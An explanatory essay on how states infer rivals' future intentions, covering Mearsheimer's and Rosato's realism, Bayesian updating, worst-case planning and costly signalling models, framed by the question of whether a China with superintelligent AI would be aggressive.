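# Inferring a rival state's future intentions from its present behavior, and the case of China and superintelligent AI

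## What it means to infer a state's intentions

In international relations, inferring a state's intentions means judging from its present behavior how it will act later, and above all whether it will threaten or use force. Governments constantly have to make these judgments. They can see what a rival's leaders say now, which weapons it buys, which treaties it signs, and how it treats its own citizens. But the choice between trading freely with a rising country and arming its neighbors depends on how that country will act in ten years, when it may have a much larger economy and army and less reason to be careful.

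Misjudging a rival's intentions can have serious consequences. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo remarks in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) that the twentieth century might have looked very different if British decision-makers had understood the scope of Nazi Germany's plans in the 1930s. She also points to the United States and China, which are each trying to judge the other's intentions. The American ambassador in Beijing spoke in 2012 of "a question mark" over China's intentions, while Chinese officials described recent American policy as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth."

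### Goals, intentions and capabilities

What China wants, what it will do and what it could do are different questions, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from answering one with evidence about another.

A state's capabilities are what it can do with its soldiers, ships, factories and technology. Its goals are the ends it wants for their own sake, such as safety, territory, prestige or the spread of an ideology. Its intentions are what it plans to do, above all about threatening or using force. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato defines intentions in nearly this way in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). He distinguishes them from goals, noting that a state that seeks only security may pursue it peacefully or by eliminating its rivals.

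A state that wants only to be safe, with an open plain between its capital and a stronger neighbor, might fortify the border and look for allies. It might also conclude that it will never be safe while the neighbor's army can cross that plain, and plan to seize the plain at the first good opportunity. Conversely, a state that wants to dominate its region may plan on decades of quiet trade because that is the easiest way to get strong. So even an observer who knew a rival's goals for certain would still not know its plans. Goals are also hard to establish. Rosato points out that historians with access to the archives still argue over whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or hegemony in Europe.

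Goals matter to a forecast because they shape which plans a state will find attractive once it is free to choose. An observer mainly needs to know how far they clash with its own. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, divides this clash into content and intensity. Content is the distance between the outcomes the state and the observer would each most like on an issue. Intensity is how much the state cares about getting its way on that issue. Goals are badly incompatible only when the distance is large and the state cares a great deal, because only then will it make large demands and be willing to fight for them.

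Compatibility can also differ from one issue to the next, so whether China is hostile is too coarse a question to have one answer. In Yoder's example, the United States knows it has a dispute with China over Taiwan but is unsure whether China will use its growing power to uphold or challenge the rules of the world economy.

Scholars use the word "intentions" differently. By "hostile intentions," Yoder means insufficiently compatible goals, while Rosato means plans to use force. The difference matters because an observer might learn a fair amount about what a rival wants but very little about what it will do. Rosato holds that great powers can never be confident about each other's intentions. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to this claim in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*

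Even "plan" is a little too definite a word for a state's intentions. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Robert Jervis took them to be the ways the state feels it will act across a wide range of future contingencies, and added that these are usually not specific, well-developed plans. There may be no document for a spy to steal. The few people who decide, for whom "the state" is shorthand, have something closer to a set of leanings, such as "we would probably move if the neighbor weakens, but probably not if the Americans stay."

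Because intentions are conditional in this way, two states with different intentions can behave alike for a long time. Yarhi-Milo sorts adversaries into three types. Expansionist states are determined to extend their power beyond their borders, status quo states want only to keep their relative position, and opportunistic states would like more power but will not pursue it while they expect to lose a lot by doing so. An opportunistic state facing a strong opponent therefore behaves much like a status quo state. The two behave differently once the expected losses fall, which is often the situation the observer cares about.

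### Why anarchy makes the question urgent

A shopkeeper who misjudges a supplier can sue, but a state that misjudges a rival has no such recourse. International relations scholars call this condition anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can protect them or enforce promises. Relations under anarchy can still be orderly for decades, with treaties, embassies and a great deal of trade. But nobody can make a powerful state keep its word, and Rosato notes in his Belfer Center brief that nobody can force powerful states to follow the institutional rules that they themselves establish.

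A government therefore has to protect itself in advance against rivals whose plans it cannot see, and it has to act quickly when power is shifting. Yoder describes a declining state that grows more vulnerable to a rising one every year, so it needs to learn the riser's goals while it is still strong enough to act on them. It will accommodate the rise if it believes those goals are compatible with its own, and try to prevent it if it believes they are not. Waiting for better evidence is risky because the evidence may arrive after the state has lost the means to act on it.

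Misjudging a rival's intentions is a serious mistake in either direction. If a government trusts a rival that intends conquest, it may help build the army that later attacks it. It spends resources and creates a new grievance if it tries to hold down a rival with no such aim.

The danger of misjudging a rival's intentions depends partly on military circumstances. Jack Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), a survey of Jervis's work, recounts the argument that anarchy does not generate the same fear everywhere. A state that trusts the wrong neighbor may have no time to correct the error if attacking is easier than defending, but it can survive being wrong for a while if defense is easier or cheaper. How much uncertainty about a rival's plans a state can tolerate may therefore depend on the weapons available.

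### What an observer has to go on

Outsiders cannot see a state's plans, so they work from things that might be connected with them: what its leaders say, what forces it builds, and how it acts abroad and at home.

Statements are the most plentiful evidence of a state's intentions and the easiest to discount. Theorists call promises of peace cheap talk because a government that means to attack can make them as easily as one that means to keep the peace. Rosato adds that a peaceful government may try to look aggressive to deter predatory states, so belligerent speeches are not a reliable guide either.

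Military forces are harder to fake and often easier to count. They are direct evidence of a state's capabilities but only indirect evidence of its intentions. In the reasoning Yarhi-Milo describes, a large change in armaments, such as a unilateral cut, reveals something about whether a state intends to make war because it changes the state's ability to do so. The weakness of this reasoning is that the same forces can serve several purposes. A great power usually has several missions that require a mix of weapons, so an armored division may be meant for defense or for invasion.

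Conduct abroad covers the wars a state fights or declines to fight, the crises it provokes, and the organizations it joins. Theorists who rely on this evidence look for acts by which the state gives up something it cannot get back or restricts what it can do afterwards. Yarhi-Milo's examples are withdrawing from a foreign military intervention and joining a binding international organization. Rosato allows that past uses of force may also be a guide if the state still has the same leader with the same goals, in the same domestic situation and international environment, though these conditions are hard to meet over ten years.

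Acts abroad also tend to have more than one explanation. In the late nineteenth century Britain, in relative decline, was trying to work out whether the rising United States shared its preference for an open world economy. American tariffs were high. That could mean that Americans rejected the open order. It could also mean, as Yoder explains, that they liked the order well enough and saw no reason to pay for it while Britain was still doing so. (Half a century later the United States was the main builder of an open trading system.)

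The last kind is a state's conduct at home, which the China argument rests on. It includes the type of government, the official ideology, the handling of unrest and the treatment of opponents. Some scholars expect democracies to be peaceful because a war-averse public restrains their leaders, and some expect governments with a shared ideology to trust each other. Yarhi-Milo describes the theory of diversionary war, which holds that leaders in difficulty at home pick fights abroad to distract the public. A policymaker who believes this theory will see riots in a rival's cities as a warning of aggression.

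### Signals and indices

A government can make any speech it likes, whatever it is planning, but it cannot so easily produce or hide riots. *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (Jervis, 1970) draws a similar distinction between signals and indices. A signal proves nothing by itself, because an honest government and a lying one can both send it. An index is itself some evidence, because observers believe it is tied to the state's actual character or intentions. Snyder describes indices as behavior that is too hard to fake, or too bound up with what the actor fundamentally is. A foreign minister's assurance is a signal, while the riots are an index, at least for someone who accepts the diversionary theory.

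Snyder equates this pair with what theorists now call cheap talk and costly signals, which fits some indices but not all. It fits when a government scraps half its missiles to prove its good faith, because a government planning an attack would lose too much by doing the same. But behavior can be hard to fake for other reasons. The riots can be an index even though nobody in the rival government gave anything up to convince foreigners.

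Indices therefore appeal to suspicious observers, who can give them more weight than promises, but they have two drawbacks. First, governments can learn which indices foreigners watch and manipulate them, a practice that Jervis also examined. If a rival's analysts treat soldiers on leave as a sign that no attack is coming, a government planning an attack can send soldiers on leave. Second, an index is only as good as the theory that connects it to what the observer wants to know. Yarhi-Milo makes this point about the riots, noting that an official who does not believe in diversionary war will regard the same unrest as an unreliable indicator.

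### How much a piece of evidence should count

There is a simple rule for how far evidence should move a belief. It is due to the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, and the most convenient version uses odds, the chance that something is true set against the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* defines the likelihood ratio as the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

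*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky 2016) illustrates the rule with a medical test. Suppose one patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4. The test comes back positive for 90 percent of the sick and 30 percent of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90 to 30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 3:4, a probability of about 43 percent.

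Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 such patients, 20 are sick and 18 of them test positive, while 80 are healthy and 24 of them test positive. The odds that a patient who tests positive is sick are therefore 18 to 24, or 3 to 4. The result should worry the patient more than before, but the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

If the test also came back positive for 90 percent of healthy people, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay at 1:4. A positive result would then be no evidence that a patient is sick, even though the test would still detect nine in ten sick patients.

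The same holds for states. Evidence that is equally likely whether a rival is hostile or peaceful doesn't help an analyst tell which it is, however alarming the evidence may be. Suppose a rival tests a new long-range missile, as a state planning aggression almost certainly would. If a frightened state with no aggressive plans would almost certainly have tested it too, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds that the rival is hostile should hardly change. The American tariffs were weak evidence for British observers for the same reason.

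The missile may still justify building defenses, because it has changed what the rival can do, but it should leave the estimate of the rival's intentions about where it was. Likewise, years of good behavior are weak evidence of peaceful intentions if a hostile state would have behaved just as well in that position.

An observer can combine several pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios, provided each piece adds information the others do not. Ten reports that trace back to a single government decision deserve roughly the weight of one. The result also depends on the observer's starting odds. If two observers agree that an act has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of hostility, but one starts at odds of 1:4 and the other at even odds, they end at 3:4 and 3:1, and neither has made an arithmetic error.

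Bayes' rule is hard to apply to states because the probabilities are hard to estimate. Doctors can count how many healthy people test positive, but nobody can run the same decade a thousand times with a peaceful China and a thousand times with a hostile one. The probabilities have to come from historical comparison and from theories about why states act as they do. Two officials who disagree about diversionary war therefore disagree about the likelihood ratio of a riot. They can't settle that dispute with Bayes' rule, but they can use it to identify what they disagree about.

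One such inference has become common in arguments about superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly surpasses human ability at almost all intellectual work. China's government censors, surveils and imprisons its critics at home, and some people conclude from this that a China with superintelligent AI and power that no rival could check would treat the rest of the world much the same way. Whether this follows depends on how much more likely such repression is in a state that would dominate others if it could than in one that only wants to keep power at home.

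## The realist claim that intentions cannot be known and can change

Realism is the tradition in international relations that explains what states do mainly by power and anarchy. Its most pessimistic branch holds that uncertainty about intentions is permanent and that diplomacy cannot remove it. Some realists come close to saying that nothing an outsider can see has much bearing on a rival's plans. If that were true, estimating how likely repression is in different kinds of states would be wasted effort.

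### Mearsheimer's argument

The best-known version comes from John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago. His *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) starts from five assumptions. As E-International Relations summarizes them, states live under anarchy, all great powers have some capacity to attack each other, no state can be certain that others will not attack it, states put survival above their other goals, and they think strategically about how to survive. The second assumption is hard to deny, because a state can attack with almost anything. Mearsheimer writes that "for every neck, there are two hands to choke it," according to MIT reading notes on the book.

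Under these assumptions, a state cannot rule out an attack by a neighbor and has nobody to turn to for help if one comes. Its safest course is to become so strong that nobody would dare attack it. Every other great power reasons the same way, so they compete for power at each other's expense even if none of them wants to attack anyone.

Uncertainty is essential to this argument, as Mearsheimer explained in an interview in *Conversations in International Relations* (2006). Kenneth Waltz, who founded the structural school to which Mearsheimer belongs, thought that anarchy and the wish to survive were enough to make states compete. Mearsheimer argues instead that if states wanted only to survive, they would have no reason to fear each other, just as people who had never known crime would have no use for locks. In his view, a state fears another only when it thinks there is some chance that the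 other has or will have aggressive plans.

*The Gathering Storm* (Mearsheimer, 2010), a lecture on China's rise, gives two reasons why states cannot be sure of each other's intentions. Present intentions are in the minds of decision makers, who have been known to lie. Future intentions are unknown because nobody can say who will be running any country's foreign policy in five or ten years, let alone what those people will want. Mearsheimer calls this "radical uncertainty."

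The realist argument that intentions can change applies even if present intentions are known. If American intelligence could record every meeting of China's top leadership and knew for certain that the leaders had no plan to attack anyone, it would still know little about the intentions of the leadership in 2036.

In the same lecture, Mearsheimer flatly forecasts that "China cannot rise peacefully." He can say this while holding that every country's future intentions are radically uncertain because he derives the forecast from the states' situation, not from what China's leaders want. He says those leaders are not necessarily bent on changing the status quo, and he expects the United States to behave aggressively too. He keeps to this view in Mearsheimer (2026), *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, where he calls great power competition endemic to the modern system of industrialized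 states.

### Rosato's "intentions pessimism"

Mearsheimer mostly assumes that states cannot know each other's intentions. Sebastian Rosato tried to prove this in a 2014/15 article, "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers", and then in a book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021). The central claim of his theory, which he calls intentions pessimism, is that great powers can "rarely if ever be confident" that their peers have benign intentions. He goes through the ways a state might learn another's plans and rejects each one.

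The direct way to learn a state's intentions is to find out what its decision makers plan. Rosato thinks this almost never works, even against an open society. He points out in his Belfer Center brief that in the United States, too, a handful of people hold the plans for using force against major rivals. They want to keep those plans secret, face little pressure to reveal them, and can lie if pressed.

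Observers therefore turn to indirect evidence, beginning with what kind of state the rival is. Rosato rules out goals, which leave a state's plans open, and he does not trust shared ideology either. His main example is the First World War, in which Germany fought four other great powers that he counts as liberal: Britain, France, Italy and the United States. He adds that nationalism is the strongest political ideology of the modern period and gives states little reason to trust or respect each other. (The German example is weaker than it looks. Whether Imperial Germany was liberal is itself disputed, because the Kaiser and his ministers answered to parliament for very little of their foreign policy.)

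Rosato also argues that voters cannot be relied on to restrain a democracy. Democratic leaders have better information than the public, a reputation for expertise and formal authority over security, and they can use these advantages to get the war they want. He concludes that democracies are no more peaceful than other states. Many scholars would agree about democracies in general but not about relations between democracies, since wars between them are very rare.

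Mearsheimer next considers whether a rival's actions can reveal its intentions. A state could show good faith by cutting its arsenal, but deep cuts may leave it vulnerable and make it look weak, and great powers have rarely made them. It could also buy only defensive weapons, but it is hard to agree on which weapons are defensive. Mearsheimer describes negotiators at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 struggling to decide whether tanks and aircraft carriers were offensive. The Chinese navy poses the same problem today. China has understandable reasons to protect its sea lanes without relying on the American navy, but a fleet that can do that in the Indian Ocean can also threaten other countries there.

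Rosato also doubts that joining international institutions reveals a state's intentions. He says that the Concert of Europe, the League of Nations and the United Nations neither required members to renounce force explicitly nor allowed penalties against those who broke the rules. That is too strong for the United Nations, whose charter obliges members to refrain from the threat or use of force and empowers the Security Council to act against violators. But his objection still holds for the largest powers, because each permanent member of the Council can veto action against itself.

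A rival may also be deceiving its observers. A state planning aggression gains by appearing peaceful until it is ready. Rosato thinks all states follow Deng Xiaoping's advice to China to hide its capacities and plans in the meantime. Every great power knows this, so each discounts what it sees the others do.

The difficulties described so far concern a state's current plans, and Rosato says they "pale" beside the difficulty of knowing its future ones. New leaders bring new ideas, and existing leaders change their minds. Shifts in power, new technology and diplomatic realignments all give governments reason to revise their plans. Plans can also change while goals stay the same. *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) is an exchange of letters among China scholars. One letter argues that even if Beijing's goals are enduring, China has acted faster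 and taken more risks as its capabilities have grown.

### Five friendships reexamined

The book's historical part examines the cases that should be hardest for a pessimist, in which great powers seem to have trusted each other. They are Germany and Russia in Bismarck's time (1871–1890), Britain and the United States (1895–1906), France and Germany (1919–1930), Japan and the United States (1919–1930), and the thaw between the United States and the Soviet Union (1985–1990). Rosato finds acute uncertainty in all five. Irfan (2023), in a review of *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, reports that in Rosato's account some of these friendships went through crises that threatened war.

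Britain and the United States are the most instructive pair. In 1895 they quarreled seriously over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, when President Grover Cleveland insisted that the United States would help decide where it ran. Over the next decade Britain gave way repeatedly. It accepted arbitration over the border, agreed in 1901 that the United States could build and control a Central American canal alone, and by 1906 had withdrawn its last garrisons from Canada. This looks very much like trust between two liberal states with a common language.

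According to Irfan, Rosato argues that Britain had other adversaries and no longer had the resources to be strong in several distant regions at once. The United States was far away and not a major threat, so Britain gave up that rivalry while still unsure of American intentions.

This is plausible, but a shortage of ships only explains why Britain had to retreat somewhere. To choose where, it had to rank its rivals by how dangerous they were. Distance and fleet sizes could have settled some of that ranking, but unless they settled all of it, British ministers were also using some estimate of what the Americans were likely to do. They may have thought American intentions were better than Germany's without ever being confident about them.

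The case also weakens the link between uncertainty and competition. Rosato says the states in his cases competed for security because they were uncertain about their rivals' intentions. But on Irfan's reading of the book, Britain and later the Soviet Union stopped competing while still uncertain. If so, uncertainty alone does not determine what a state will do, and explaining its behavior requires knowing what other pressures it faced.

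Irfan objects to the Soviet case for a different reason. A great power ought to have the means to compete, and the Soviet Union of the late 1980s could no longer keep competing with its main adversary, so its retreat may be weak evidence of how great powers behave. Mearsheimer explains the end of the Cold War in a similar way. His interviewers in *Conversations in International Relations* pointed out that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had cut forces suited to surprise attack and had stopped treating the Third World as an ideological battleground. The West gradually found it hard to keep believing that he was hiding hostile intentions. Mearsheimer replied that Gorbachev never managed to signal benign intentions, and that what changed was Soviet power, since the country "collapsed before our eyes."

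Evidence that Western governments relaxed before the collapse would support the interviewers, while evidence that they relaxed only afterwards would support Mearsheimer. He said that anyone who showed that states can communicate their intentions to each other would deal his theory "a mortal blow." He also kept asking how exactly a state does that, which is a fair question.

### No certainty is not the same as no information

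Four scholars answered Rosato's article in the winter of 2015/16, in the exchange by Glaser and colleagues, which also includes Rosato's reply. All four had worked on ways of judging intentions that he had rejected. Charles Glaser is a realist who thinks that the danger states face depends heavily on military technology and geography, and that their choice of arms can reveal something about their motives. Andrew Kydd built the standard formal model of how a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful by taking risks that a hostile one would not. Mark Haas studies ideology as a source of perceived threat, and John Owen studies it as a reason why liberal states trust one another.

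Rosato maintains his position in *Against Optimism*, a chapter of the 2021 book, where he rejects six arguments for thinking that states can sometimes read each other's intentions. These are that firsthand information is occasionally available; that a state's declarations, its interests and its actions can each be a reliable guide; that weak clues can be dependable in combination; and that today's intentions are a guide to tomorrow's. He concludes that it is almost impossible for great powers to trust each other.

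Most of the dispute seems to depend on the argument about combining clues. Rosato usually objects that a piece of evidence is consistent with either kind of plan, because a peaceful state and a hostile one might both sign the treaty. The same is true of nearly all evidence, including a positive medical test. Evidence is uninformative only if it is equally likely under both plans (a likelihood ratio of 1), and being consistent with both does not establish that.

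Suppose an observer starts with odds of 1:4 that a rival is hostile, a probability of 20 percent. It then sees an act that a benign state is three times as likely to perform as a hostile one. The odds fall to 1:12, or about 8 percent. A second independent clue of the same strength lowers them to 1:36, or just under 3 percent, and a third lowers them to 1:108, or under 1 percent. No number of such clues will bring the probability to zero, so Mearsheimer is right that the observer can never be certain, but it has still learned a great deal about the rival's intentions.

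Rosato could reply that clues from a deceiver are not independent. A government that planned to attack in fifteen years might sign the treaty, keep its speeches mild and hold back its navy, all for the same reason. An observer who multiplied the three ratios would be counting a single decision three times. This is a strong objection to adding up acts that require little sacrifice from the rival. It has less force against acts that would be too damaging for a hostile state to imitate, and Rosato and Kydd mainly disagree about whether such acts exist. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the optimists' view that benign states should always be able to find signals that require enough sacrifice to be credible but not so much that they are too risky to send.

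Intentions can change, but knowing a state's plans today surely helps to some degree in predicting its plans ten years from now. Leaders are replaced, but a state's geography, its military commitments and much of its bureaucracy usually outlast them. The connection between present and future plans weakens with time and could break in a revolution or a succession struggle.

### Acting on the possible or on the probable

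An observer that can learn something about a rival's intentions, but never everything, still has to decide how to respond to, say, a 3 percent chance of attack. In *Dueling Realisms* (1997), Stephen Brooks argued that realists had been giving two different answers without noticing. Neorealists, meaning Waltz and those who follow his approach, such as Mearsheimer, assume that the mere possibility of attack drives states, which therefore always plan for the worst case. Other realists, whom Brooks calls postclassical, assume that states respond to how probable an attack is.

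Brooks finds three reasons that neorealists give for planning for the worst: war can destroy a state, intentions can never be known for certain and can change overnight, and only a state's own defenses offer real protection. He accepts that all three may be true but denies that they make worst-case planning necessary. Armies are expensive, so a rational government could still spend less on defense when an attack is unlikely. The worst-case outlook is therefore an added assumption about how fearful states are, and Brooks thinks it explains most of what neorealists attribute to anarchy. He also finds it ironic that neorealists criticize older realists for relying on a theory of human nature and then rely on one themselves, with fear in place of aggression.

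Suppose that arming against a rival costs 5 units of national wealth, that being caught unarmed by a hostile rival costs 100, and that arming prevents the loss entirely. A state that weighs outcomes by their probability should arm if 100 × p is greater than 5, where p is the probability that the rival is hostile, which means arming at any probability above 5 percent. In the example above, the observer should arm at 20 percent and at 8 percent but can stop at 3 percent.

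A state that plans for the worst case ignores p. It compares the worst outcome if it arms, a loss of 5, with the worst outcome if it does not, a loss of 100, so it always arms. Decision theorists call this rule minimax because it minimizes the maximum loss, and Brooks suggests that it fits neorealism better than the usual method of weighing outcomes by probability. No evidence about the rival short of certainty could change what such a state does.

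The two rules lead to the same policy when the stakes are high enough. If the loss from being caught unarmed were 1,000 units instead of 100, the threshold would drop to half of one percent, and even the observer who has seen three reassuring clues should arm. So a government can reject worst-case reasoning in principle and still end up with the same policy. But it cannot treat all rivals alike, because its policy still depends on estimates that evidence can change.

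A government can make some of those estimates without knowing anything about its rival's plans. Brooks lists material conditions, apart from the balance of forces, that make war more or less likely. They include whether technology favors the attacker, how far apart the states are, and how profitable conquest is. Conquest is less profitable, for instance, when a country's wealth comes from knowledge-intensive industry than when it comes from mines and heavy factories. Kirshner, a classical realist, makes the basic point that under anarchy conquest and even annihilation are always possible but not necessary.

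The choice between the two rules matters most for preventive war. A state that plans for the worst has a reason to cripple a rising power before that power can do the same to it. Brooks argues that for a state that responds to probability, a preventive war adds to security only if there is a significant chance that the rising state will use force once it is dominant, because the war itself is costly and risky.

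Mearsheimer's interviewers pressed him on this point over Iraq. They asked whether his theory justified an invasion, since nobody could be sure that a nuclear-armed Iraq would keep its weapons away from terrorists over the next 10 or 15 years. Mearsheimer, who had opposed the war, answered that containment was far superior on a cost-benefit analysis. He also said Iraq was "highly unlikely" to hand over a bomb, since it would lose control of the weapon and risk devastating retaliation. He was estimating the probability of a hostile dictatorship's future conduct from its incentives. The estimate was sensible, and Brooks says the other kind of realist makes estimates like this.

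### What this means for repression and for democracies

Rosato argues against optimists who infer peaceful intentions from democracy or good conduct, but his reasoning applies equally to pessimists who infer aggressive intentions from repression. If a state's form of government is weak evidence of whether it plans to use force, outsiders cannot tell whether a government is planning war or peace from the fact that it imprisons its critics. Someone who dismisses China's decades without a major war because intentions are hidden and can change cannot then treat the camps in Xinjiang as clear evidence of those intentions. On Rosato's theory, Washington would have reason to fear a very powerful China even if China held free elections.

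It may still be reasonable to treat good conduct abroad and repression at home differently as evidence. A government that plans aggression has good reason to behave well abroad until it is strong enough, so good conduct is suspect. Repression is unlikely to be a deception, because a peaceful government has little to gain abroad by jailing its own citizens. But repression may have no bearing on foreign policy, since governments mostly repress to stay in power at home. Comparing many states over many years can help show whether it does. Anyone who argues this way, however, has already abandoned intentions pessimism and is asking how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis.

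If nobody can be confident about the intentions of a great power, nobody can be confident about those of the United States either. In *The Gathering Storm* (2010), Mearsheimer considers how his own country looks from Beijing. He notes that every American president since the Cold War had committed himself to keeping the United States the strongest power. The country accounted for 43 percent of the world's military spending in 2009 and had been at war in 14 of the 21 years since the Cold War ended. It also sent aircraft carriers to the Taiwan Strait in 1996. Mearsheimer remarks that the forces Americans think of as defensive do not look that way "at the other end of the rifle barrel."

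He also recalls how the United States came to dominate its own hemisphere. It spread from the Atlantic to the Pacific in the nineteenth century under elected governments, and the American politician Henry Cabot Lodge observed that no other people of that century matched its record of conquest and territorial expansion. CNAS's *Why John J. Mearsheimer Is Right (About Some Things)* (2012) describes a seminar in which Mearsheimer plays China at the blackboard and tells his students that he can't trust the United States, because states can never be certain about each other's intentions.

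To get a better answer, an analyst in Beijing would have to estimate how likely the United States is to use force against China, and in what circumstances. Americans' freedom at home would matter to that estimate only to the extent that it affects how their government treats foreigners.

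## How costly signals tell one kind of state from another

Mearsheimer asked how exactly one state makes its intentions known to another. The fullest answer comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

A benign rival would rather cooperate with an observer than exploit it, while a hostile rival would rather exploit it. Both gain if the observer believes they want peace, so both promise it. This cheap talk doesn't change the observer's trust, meaning the probability it assigns to the rival being benign.

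A costly signal is an act that a state of the other type would find too expensive to imitate, so its cost must differ between the types. Suppose the observer's trust is worth 10 to either type. If a message costs both types 3, both send it, and if it costs both 12, neither does. The observer learns something only if the message costs, say, 3 for a benign state and 12 for a hostile one. Yoder points out that the signal has to be costly for the dishonest sender but need not cost the honest one anything.

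The idea of costly signals came into international relations from economics. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, traces it to Michael Spence's work on job markets in the 1970s. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but a degree takes less effort for an able student than for a weak one. Employers can therefore use degrees to identify able applicants even if, as Spence assumed, studying does not make anyone more productive.

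Words alone can sometimes be informative, when lying would lead the listener to respond in a way that hurts the speaker. In the 1960s, by Yoder's account, the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable because the admission gave up any chance of concessions on Czechoslovakia. This works between known adversaries, who want each other to know what they care about most. A state trying to look harmless wants to hide its priorities, so it will blame each aggressive act on whichever issue matters least to the observer, as Nazi Germany did when it claimed to want only to reunify ethnic Germans.

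### Four ways to pay for a signal

Most work on costly signals in international relations builds on the distinction between tying hands and sinking costs in Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997).

A leader ties their hands by making a commitment that will be damaging to break. If a president tells voters that the country will defend an ally and then does nothing, the voters may conclude that the president is weak or incompetent. Scholars call this political damage audience costs. A leader sinks costs by spending money now that can't be recovered whatever happens next, for instance to mobilize troops.

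Tying hands carries no penalty for a leader who really will fight, because the penalty applies only to backing down. Such a leader can make the strongest commitment available, so a bluffer who wants to look the same must risk the full penalty. Fearon inferred that a half-hearted commitment can be worse than none, since a determined leader would have made a stronger one. But if the rival misjudges the situation and presses on anyway, a leader with tied hands may have to fight, and Fearon concluded that tying hands brings a greater risk of war than sinking costs does.

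A sunk cost falls on the honest leader too, but it can still separate the types of state because they stand to gain different amounts. A state that values a disputed province at 10 can come out ahead after spending 5 to convince its rival, but a state that values it at 3 cannot.

Quek noticed that these two methods differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. These two differences allow four kinds of signal, and Fearon's methods cover only two of them.

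One of the missing combinations is what Quek calls installment costs, which the sender pays later whether or not it keeps its word. The United States has kept nuclear weapons at bases in allied countries since the Cold War. These weapons would add little in a nuclear war, since American missiles can reach their targets from the United States, but they help convince others that Washington would defend those allies. Building the base is a sunk cost. Guarding the weapons, paying the crews and living with the risk of an accident are installment costs, and Quek roughly estimates the upkeep of a single NATO nuclear base at $260 million a year. The weakness of the method is that the sender may stop paying, so observers should discount the payments due furthest in the future.

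The other missing combination is reducible costs, which the sender pays at once but can recover, at least partly, by doing what it said it would do. A government that builds bomb shelters spends the money immediately. If it does go to war, the shelters reduce its losses, while a bluffer gets nothing back. When President Kennedy announced the naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he also evacuated the families of the Americans stationed at the Guantanamo base. This removed one reason not to fight a war, though it did nothing to help the United States win one. Quek notes that a report of American hospitals preparing for casualties reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, just before he wrote to propose a settlement. But Khrushchev had also learned that American forces had gone on high alert and that an invasion might be near, so nobody can say how much the hospital report mattered.

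Quek tested all four methods on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a piece of territory. The signal's cost to X was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Each participant read about only one method and one cost, then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Method | When the sender pays | What keeping its word does to the cost | Average rating at a cost of 0, 2 and 10 |
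|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once | Nothing | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Installment cost | Later | Nothing | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Tied hands | Later | Avoids it | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Reducible cost | At once | Recovers it | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

For sunk costs and tied hands, a large cost raised the ratings but a small one did not, which fits Fearon's suspicion of half-hearted signals. Installment costs had the weakest effect, and the difference between a cost of 10 and a cost of 0 could easily have been due to chance. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable with each increase in cost.

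Comparisons are most reliable within each row. A signal that costs nothing is the same under all four methods, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, presumably because the descriptions were worded differently. Participants also found costless threats more credible than the theory predicts. Fifty-four percent of those who read about the sunk-cost signal at a cost of 0 found the threat credible.

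All these results concern threats, but a promise of peace can carry the same kinds of cost. A government might scrap some of its missiles (a sunk cost) or sign a treaty that lets others cut off trade if it cheats (tied hands). It might agree to host foreign inspectors for twenty years (an installment cost). Or it might convert its tank factories to make tractors, an expense it recovers only if it stays at peace.

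### Kydd's reassurance game

Andrew Kydd set out his model of reassurance in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives a version with simple payoffs, which lets us work out when a benign state would take a risk that a hostile one would not.

Two states each know their own type but not the other's. They meet twice, and each time both choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. After the first round each sees what the other did. In the second round, which has the larger stakes in most versions, the payoffs are:

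| | Both cooperate | It exploits the other | Both defect | The other exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign state | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Hostile state | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

Benign and hostile states fear exploitation equally, and both do poorly when everyone defects. They differ only in whether they prefer to cooperate with a cooperative partner or exploit it. In game theory, the benign state's preferences are those of the stag hunt, and the hostile state's are those of the prisoner's dilemma.

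In the last round a hostile state always defects. It gets 1 instead of 0.67 if the other state cooperates, and 0.33 instead of 0 if the other defects. A benign state's best choice depends on its trust, t. Suppose it expects a benign counterpart to cooperate. If it cooperates, it gets 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise, which averages t. If it defects, it gets 2/3 with probability t and 1/3 otherwise, which averages (1 + t)/3. So it cooperates if

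t ≥ (1 + t)/3, which means t ≥ 1/2.

The threshold of one half depends on these particular payoffs. If exploitation left a state with −1 instead of 0, cooperating would be worth 2t − 1 on average, and a benign state would need t to be at least 0.8. So the more a state stands to lose from misplaced trust, the more trust it needs before it cooperates. This part of the realist argument still holds in the model.

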